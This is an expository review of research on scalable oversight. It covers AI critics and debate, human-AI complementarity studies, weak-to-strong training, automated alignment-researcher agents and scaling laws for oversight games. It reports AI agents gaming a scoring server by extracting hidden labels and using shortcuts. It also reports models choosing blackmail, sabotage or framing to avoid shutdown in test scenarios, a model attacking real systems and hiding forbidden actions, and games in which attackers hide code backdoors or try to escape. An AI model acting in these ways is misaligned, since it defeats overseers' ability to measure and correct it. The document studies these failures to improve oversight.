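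Ordinary raters would get ten minutes to accept or reject an answer. One group would see the answer alone, another with one critique, a third after a debate and a fourth after a consultancy. The debaters should be models trained to win, since untrained ones may not have found the judge's weak points. The researchers would count both faulty answers accepted and sound answers rejected, because a critic that made raters suspicious of everything would score well on faulty answers alone. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 raters in each group for each kind of fault, nearly four times as many as in Carro's debate group.

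The copies with misplaced emphasis would matter most. If debate helped raters notice the false statements and omissions but not the misplaced emphasis, developers could use it to check the facts in the shift manager's advice, but not the recommendation.

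## Do people helped by AI still catch its mistakes?

The judge of a debate hears from two AI systems that disagree, but raters more often get help from only one, which may have made the mistake they are supposed to find. Its help could make raters better at spotting mistakes or just more willing to accept them, and their average accuracy is not enough to tell which.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practise supervising AI that knows more than its overseers. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or looking anything up. A method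 that kept passing such tests would deserve some confidence on tasks that no expert could score.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task consisted of exam questions, many in specialist subjects. In the other, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story.

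| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about 10 points better than the model alone, largely by testing its answers. They asked for definitions before an answer, cleared the conversation and asked again, or requested a quotation and searched the story for it. They found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up. This is discouraging for tasks that need judgement.

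The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It had ten participants, and the researchers excluded the best performer on each task because those two beat the model without any help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which isn't possible on a judgement task. Even with this feedback, they became overconfident. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, and the combined vote was wrong 19% of the time even at maximum confidence.

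### Measuring what people add

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a large test of it on tasks related to AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item without help, and three others rated it with each of two kinds of help. Each group's most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which was among the strongest available at the time.

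The study relies on three measures:

opportunity = P(people right, AI wrong)

risk = P(people wrong, AI right)

ceiling = P(AI right) + opportunity

The ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect selector, which would pick the right answer whenever either side had it. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and unaided people on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Out of 1,000 items, that means both were right on 498, only Sonnet on 155, only people on 127, and neither on 220. A perfect selector would therefore score

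65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

and would fail only on the 22.0% that both got wrong.

If people's mistakes were independent of Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347), and the ceiling would be 87%. The gap between 87% and 78% shows how much their mistakes overlap, mostly because some items are hard for everyone.

People were still a better complement to a model than a second model was. On the test items, a selector that always picked the correct answer when either source gave one would score 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, but 78.1% to 79.1% with one of them and the raters. In one group of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake on only two. People also refused 48 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet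 refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

This is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes, which is one premise of assisted judgement. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which models still made many mistakes, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for an assistant's everyday work. On the dataset closest to advice, in which raters guessed which reply a user had preferred, people were right on 46% of the test items and Sonnet on 53%, both close to chance. Raters didn't see the earlier conversation, so they may have lacked information they needed to choose well.

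### Higher scores, fewer corrections

One kind of help, suggested answers, showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order and Sonnet's confidence was hidden, so that raters wouldn't simply pick the one it was most confident in. In the other kind, subtasks, Gemini split the item into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank.

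Overall accuracy changed little: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. On the items Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. People made up for this by agreeing with the models more often when the models were right. The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 items (one total is off by one because of rounding).

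| Per 1,000 items | Unaided, against Sonnet | Suggested answers from Sonnet | Unaided, against Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 653 | 653 | 634 | 634 |
| People right, model wrong | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| People wrong, model right | 155 | 107 | 142 | 69 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |

With suggested answers, people avoided 48 of their own mistakes but missed 56 of Sonnet's that they would otherwise have corrected. With subtasks, they avoided 73 and missed 52, and did slightly better than Gemini alone. This is a small case of complementarity, although Sonnet alone did about as well.

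Someone who needs as many right answers as possible might accept this tradeoff. A developer who trains a model on the ratings has more reason to worry, because a rater who catches 80 of the model's mistakes instead of 132 is a weaker safeguard, even with a higher score.

Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the suggestions. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the preferred-reply items. In one case, the trading agent had mentioned the insider tips in its report, and all three unaided raters correctly said that the report wasn't deceptive. Three other raters saw both possible answers with reasons, and all three chose "deceptive", though with less confidence than the unaided raters.

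Subtasks caused errors in a different way. On questions about cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Another item asked raters to identify a Danish film director from the gap between his birth year and those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but raters saw only its answers to the subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

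Splitting a task into parts can also obscure its purpose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, break down conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively into smaller questions. Its questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The final answers were wrong on all 17 deception items in the test, although the model had got 14 of them right by itself. Similarly, a rater who checked every sum and clause in the advice to the shift manager could lose sight of whether the manager should resign.

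The comparisons in Shi's study are observational, because the researchers recruited separately for each condition and nothing shows that they assigned people at random. Some of the groups were also small. All the unaided ratings of robot tasks came from only 11 people, so a few careful raters could have affected the results.

The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with could search on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of 300 questions that people could look up, suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Without those questions, suggested answers would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it by 0.8. But lack of search can't explain every drop, because accuracy also fell on detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, where there was little to look up. It went from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9%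 with subtasks.

People don't always defer this much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked individual legal requirements with an AI's recommendations and caught most of its mistakes. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided reviewers had been right, but they gained more by following correct ones. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so reviewers had much to gain from following it. Mistakes may also be easier to see when people judge one requirement at a time than when they read a long piece of advice.

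### Evidence without a verdict

Both kinds of help in Shi's study gave people the AI's conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested help that left those conclusions out. Working at Google DeepMind, they built an AI fact-checker for sentences from Gemini's replies. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

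Showing raters only search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

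The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works as their raters improve.

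For the shift manager's question, a rater could see the clause, the sick-pay rule and the mortgage figures without the recommendation to resign, which would help with checking facts. But the assistant would still choose the evidence, and if it had overlooked the sick-pay rule, its quotations wouldn't include that rule.

### Choosing between the human and the AI answer

A developer can also collect both answers and choose between them for each item. Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote otherwise. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but only on 60.5% of the 280 that went to people, who got 71.3% of them right. The expected gain is

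(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

and accuracy did rise to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters saw the evidence.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of complementarity, but it probably overstates the benefit. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to report the result. Some of the raters who saw the evidence had also taken part in earlier rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

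The method improved accuracy much less on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues tried it on knowledge questions, long texts, reasoning and deception, and accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. That is about four more right answers out of 952, and the study was far too small to rule out chance as the cause. The opportunity was only 8.9%, partly because unaided people were right on just 49.9% of items.

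Shi and colleagues had more room to improve accuracy by choosing between human and AI answers, but they gained little. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. On average, the automatic choice scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, but a perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

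Better calibration alone wouldn't fix this. Suppose an AI gives 800 answers with 90% confidence and 200 with 50% confidence, and is right exactly that often, so it is perfectly calibrated. It still makes 180 mistakes, 80 of them among the confident answers, which no sensible rule would send to a person. Sending the other 200 to people helps only if those people get more than 100 right.

A score called AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AI in the example scores about 0.72. In Shi's study, Sonnet scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.68, so both left many mistakes among their confident answers. Rescaling the confidence figures, such as by changing every 90% to 80%, can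 improve calibration without improving this score if the answers stay in the same order.

A model that is well calibrated across many tasks combined can still be poorly calibrated on each one. After rescaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points across all datasets together, but 14 to 18 points within a typical dataset. On Xu's deception tasks, AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level, however the researchers measured confidence. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't always reveal a mistake, because a model can make the same one every time. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, all of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed on the wrong choice, and a correct human answer was not used because Sonnet appeared certain.

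A model's confidence score can correctly identify hard questions, but people may find those questions even harder. Xu and colleagues examined the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got 37.7% of them right, while individual unaided raters got 28.4%.

When raters saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy on these items rose to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. That seems too strong, since raters didn't become worse at catching the model's mistakes, although the help mostly improved their accuracy where the model was right.

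### What successful help would have to show

Raters who get help should be right at least as often as unaided raters on the items the AI gets wrong. Quotations passed this test in Jain's study, at least until people had practised, but suggested answers and subtasks failed it in Shi's study. Higher average accuracy can't replace this test, because people can raise their average by copying a good model.

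The person and the AI together must also be more accurate than either one alone. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes but also overturns 40 right answers. The total falls to 940. The better the AI becomes, the more harm a small rate of false alarms does. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that people have more difficulty improving the result when the AI performs better than they do.

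A convincing experiment would assign raters to each kind of help at random, fix any cut-off before the test and repeat the comparison once people had practised. It would include plenty of answers the AI got wrong with high confidence, since a selection rule would probably never send those to a person. It would also measure the time people spent, because in Shi's study help sometimes made people much slower without making them more accurate.

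Mitchell and colleagues' idea of having people write down their own view first is promising. Raters could then look at evidence and explain any change of mind. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did worse when the AI presented its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. But a first answer helps only if the rater has some idea of what a good one would be. A rater who has never heard of the sick-pay rule would leave it out, as the assistant did.

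To study advice, researchers would also need a reliable way to decide when the AI was wrong. For its preferred-reply items, Shi's study treated the user's own choice as the right answer. If the shift manager preferred a reply telling her to quit tomorrow, a rater who warned her about her sick pay would count as mistaken, and help that taught raters to predict her choice would seem successful.

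## Does training on what people can check carry over to what they cannot?

If raters can't judge the advice to the shift manager even with help, a developer could still train the assistant on their judgements of simpler cases, such as cancelling an insurance policy, and leave questions like hers unrated. The assistant might then learn to write whatever satisfies a rater. That may not be the best answer to a question like hers, and no rater would be checking it.

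Most experiments on this question replace the human rater with a small AI model and use the correct answers only for scoring. In a few others, developers study conduct by training a model to behave well in one kind of situation and testing it in another.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the rater's place and trains a larger one. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the experiment like this:

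1. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
4. They tested all three models on examples with known answers.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

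PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher picks the better of two replies 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80% (these figures are invented). Then

PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 would mean only that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and in this example the student would still be wrong one time in five. PGR is also unstable when the gap is narrow. If the ceiling were 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

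A student can outperform its teacher when the mistakes in the labels are random, because these mostly cancel out, as they do for a reward model. If the mistakes are systematic, the student can learn them too. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest teachers. When the student had to predict which ChatGPT reply people preferred, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Of these tasks, this one is closest to judging advice, and it is also what a reward model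 does.

Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On the language questions, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. No remedy worked on every task. For example, training through a series of models of intermediate size helped with chess but not with preferences.

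When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to PGR on preferences, but finding that moment required the correct labels. A developer who trains on advice would not have those labels. Kenton's team had the same difficulty with AI judges.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are human. Their students had never learned to imitate a small model, whereas a future assistant will have learned from a great deal of human text what people tend to think and say, so it could copy a rater's mistakes much more easily. The researchers also suspect that many of the tasks appeared in some form in the students' original training text, which would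 make the right answers easier to draw out. Both problems would make the results too optimistic.

### Nine agents look for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had made much more progress on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student chose the better of two chat replies. In two others, it decided whether a maths solution or a computer program was correct.

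Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The simplest trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher. The fourth, unsupervised elicitation, tries to draw the right labels out of the strong model without a teacher. In this case it started from the answers the model gave before any training on the task. The best PGR on the chat replies was 0.23.

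The researchers then gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague direction to start in, such as reweighting the training examples. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that in a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

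The comparison was uneven because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also consult the server as often as they liked, so the correct labels guided their search even though the finished method did not train on them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice set. The result shows that a good method existed for these two models, but not that anyone could have found it without access to the correct labels.

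### A method that corrects the teacher

The clearest of the agents' ideas estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and corrects its labels accordingly. It reached a PGR of 0.78, and it works as follows:

1. Before any training, the strong model says which reply it thinks is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. Its average leaning gives a starting probability.
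2. For each example, the method records how confident the teacher was, how steady the strong model's leaning was, and whether the two agree.
3. It estimates how often the teacher is right on examples with those features. Since it has no correct answers, it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most likely, given the strong model's leanings.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The result is called a posterior.
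5. The student trains on these posteriors. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and goes through the correction and training again.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. The teacher prefers B, but is right only 60% of the time on examples like this one. The probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

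so the student learns to favour A, against its teacher. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.31 and the student would learn to favour B.

The correction depends on which reply the strong model initially prefers. Suppose the strong model and its teacher both wrongly prefer the reply that leaves out the shift manager's sick pay. With the same 80% and 60%, the formula raises the probability that this reply is better to 86%, so the strong model becomes more confident in the mistake it shares with its teacher.

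### Where the new methods broke down

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods for chat replies on maths and code, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much poorer on code.

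The researchers tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but it did not help. It gained 0.5 points on a test of which replies people find helpful, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a starting probability of 52% instead of 80% would give 0.42, so the student would follow its teacher. The researchers think their question may have been too crude, because it made the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

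According to the technical report, this production test used the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed. But another method had scored 0.97, and nobody has reported a production test of it.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one agent had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them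 only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

For code, Wen and colleagues trained the student on easy and medium problems and also tested it on harder ones, which is close to the situation of a developer who trains on simple advice. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder problems, so a shortcut can carry over just as a skill can. If good answers happened to be longer in both the insurance and employment cases, a model that preferred long answers would appear to have learned to give advice.

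### From giving advice to behaving well

Training can also change how a model acts when it is working on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up Anthropic's finding, a year earlier, that AI models in fictional scenarios sometimes chose blackmail to avoid being shut down. Its main measure was the average of three such tests, in which a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after different kinds of training (a token is a word or part of a word).

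| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant did not face this dilemma itself and only had to give a thoughtful reply. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests.

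The advice data also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like these, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes a test less useful as a warning without fixing much else.

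The improvement depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%, even though the conversations covered the same subject. Kutasov and colleagues believe that models learn more from the reasons for a choice than from examples of the choice alone. The second and third rows of the table support this, because the assistant behaves well in both sets of cases and only the quality of its reasoning differs.

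Other training material unlike the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similar gains persisted after later reinforcement learning. The researchers say they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

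These are the most encouraging results for relying on generalization. But the tests concern acts that people readily recognize as wrong, such as blackmail, which a rater can condemn without legal training. An assistant could behave impeccably in all three scenarios and still give the shift manager poor advice because it overlooked her sick pay.

A wider range of training targets also seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and hiding uncertainty. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easy ones.

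For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing reduced the faults in almost all of the open-ended audits and also worked on larger models. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. For advice, this suggests training on checkable decisions from many parts of life, such as insurance, tenancy and medical appointments, and keeping at least one subject back for testing. But doing better than an untreated model is a fairly weak test. The sycophancy benchmarks also need a known truth, because they test whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

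Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is less hopeful about alignment training as a whole. Writing for the team in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has been investigating cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so they have evidently not prevented all such behaviour.

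The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of their early attempts generalized badly, and they identified the data that worked by testing many versions. A developer can do that for blackmail, where a test shows which version is better. Choosing between two sets of training data for career advice would be much harder.

### Testing without an answer key

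PGR requires correct labels both to train the ceiling model and to score the test, and there are none for the shift manager's question. A developer with plenty of these labels could train on them directly and would not need to rely on carry-over. This is why Bowkis and colleagues say developers have to predict how a model will generalize to such tasks. Researchers can still get some indirect evidence.

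Researchers can use questions that do have answers and hide the answer key from everyone involved in the training, as in sandwiching. Wen's agents showed how easily a hidden key leaks, since every score the server returned revealed a little about it. Chen and colleagues set stricter conditions, in which agents submitted a trained model without seeing the test questions or knowing that the final benchmark existed. The remaining weakness is that questions with a key may differ from those without one in a way that affects whether the training carries over. A hard programming problem has a right answer that a computer can confirm, but even an easier version of "should I resign?" does not.

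Later outcomes provide evidence about whether advice was good without anyone having to judge it in advance. Bowkis and colleagues note that correcting mistakes this way works better in physics than in psychology, where it is harder to confirm that a hypothesis is true. Advice is more like psychology, and one person's outcome is weak evidence. But researchers could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of an assistant and ask them a year later whether they regretted their decision. If 30% of one group and 25% of the other regretted it, the study would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After a year, both versions would probably be out of date, and people who never learned about the sick pay they gave up might not regret their decision.

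Some parts of the advice can be checked sooner. The assistant might predict that the shift manager's employer will agree to day shifts, or that her savings will last five months, and she will find out whether it was right. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to take its advice more seriously, but it would not show that the assistant had given enough weight to her health.

Consistency tests need neither a key nor a long wait. Burns and colleagues suggest that the answers a developer wants from a strong model should agree with each other, which researchers can check without labels. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used this idea in two places. It searched the strong model's internal states for a pattern that sorted replies consistently into two groups. The search could not tell which group contained the better replies, so the method chose whichever interpretation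 agreed with the weak teacher most of the time. It then rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies changed places:

consistency = 1 − |P(A is better) − (1 − P(B is better))|

where each probability comes from a different order. If the student gives A a 90% chance in one order and B a 40% chance in the other, its consistency is 1 − |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.7. A student that always preferred the longer reply could score a perfect 1. And once a developer trains on consistency, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the answers are good, so some of the checks should stay out of the training.

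### A test with human teachers

The most useful next experiment would replace the small teacher model with people, because their mistakes are the ones an assistant might learn to imitate. Specialists would prepare several hundred realistic decisions in subjects such as employment, housing and health, and agree on the facts that a good answer to each must take into account. For a case like the shift manager's, these would include the sick pay. The researchers would then train three copies of one model:

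- The first would learn from ordinary raters' verdicts on the difficult cases, including whatever the raters missed.
- The second would learn from the same raters' verdicts on simple cases that they can check.
- The third would learn from the specialists' verdicts on other difficult cases, which sets the ceiling.

Suppose the first copy took the necessary facts into account in 40% of new cases, the second in 64% and the third in 80%. Training on simple cases would have closed

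(64 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.6

of the gap. A result near 0 would mean that it was no better than training on flawed verdicts.

The researchers would have to test each copy only once, on subjects they had not used to tune the method. They should write down beforehand which subjects they expect the training to carry over to and which they don't. Burns and colleagues ask whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's errors on a new task without labels. A developer who relies on generalization for advice needs such estimates more than a high average PGR, because an average of 0.6 could come from good results on housing and none on health. Developers who had repeatedly predicted such failures would have some basis for deciding whether to trust the assistant with a question that no panel can mark, such as how much strain on her heart the shift manager should accept to keep her house.

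## Does the shortfall grow as the assistant improves?

A developer who can supervise today's assistant, with critics or by training on simple cases, will also need to supervise its successors. Supervision can fall behind because raters get worse at telling good answers from bad ones, because the assistant produces more than anyone reviews, or because verdicts come too late to prevent harm or guide training. Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a developer could hire enough raters to review every answer within a day, and all of them might still miss the problem with the shift manager's sick pay.

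### Supervision on a budget

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that an AI taking too many actions for people to investigate thoroughly is a more central case than an AI whose actions nobody could understand, which is what people who discuss scalable oversight often picture. In the case he describes, people would eventually understand any single action if they investigated it for long enough, so the purpose of better methods is to reach a given quality of review with less human time.

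On this view, a developer has to choose a review budget for each output, which determines how subtle a mistake raters can find. Suppose the developer has 10,000 hours of review time. Ordinary raters who spend ten minutes on each answer could give 60,000 verdicts. If a doctor, a lawyer and a mortgage adviser spend five hours between them on each answer, they could give 2,000. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to collect far fewer and far more expensive verdicts. Progress in AI would then make one part of supervision easier.

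Volume is a bigger problem once people are using the assistant. Spending ten minutes a week on one conversation for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 200 million hours, or five million people working full time. A developer can find common faults with much less. If the assistant left out sick pay in 5% of the conversations where it mattered, a random sample of 45 would contain at least one such case with a probability of

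1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

no matter how many users there were. But the reviewer would have to recognize the omission, and a sample taken afterwards does nothing for the shift manager if her conversation was one of the 5%.

Shlegeris also distinguishes having too few verdicts from getting them too late. If a person must approve an agent's risky actions, the agent sits idle until they do, which gives its owner a reason to rush the review. Delay also makes training less effective, because the verdicts concern answers from an older version of the model.

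### How skill at overseeing grows with ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the quality of oversight changes with ability. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, usually a more capable model, that tries to get past it. Many language models played both roles, and each received a separate Elo rating for each. If the overseer has rating O and the attacker has rating A, then

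P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. If the attacker is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, g, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. They fitted a curve with three parts:

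- Below some level g₁, a model can't really play, and its rating in the game stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its rating rises in a straight line, by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, it plays as well as the game allows, and more ability doesn't help.

If both models improve equally, the shortfall grows when α is higher for attackers than for overseers. Suppose overseers gain 0.8 points in the game for each point of general ability and attackers gain 0.3. If both models improve by 100 general points, the overseer gains 50 points on the attacker. With the two values reversed, it loses 50. An unaided human overseer does not improve when a new model comes out, so only the attacker's α matters in that case.

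| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

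The debate result is much higher than the others, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. Oversight succeeds even less often as the attacker's lead over the overseer grows. In three of the four games, though, overseers gained more from general ability than attackers did, so oversight in those games should get easier if the overseer's general ability keeps up with the attacker's. In Backdoor Code, the exception, stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, but they weren't better at hiding it.

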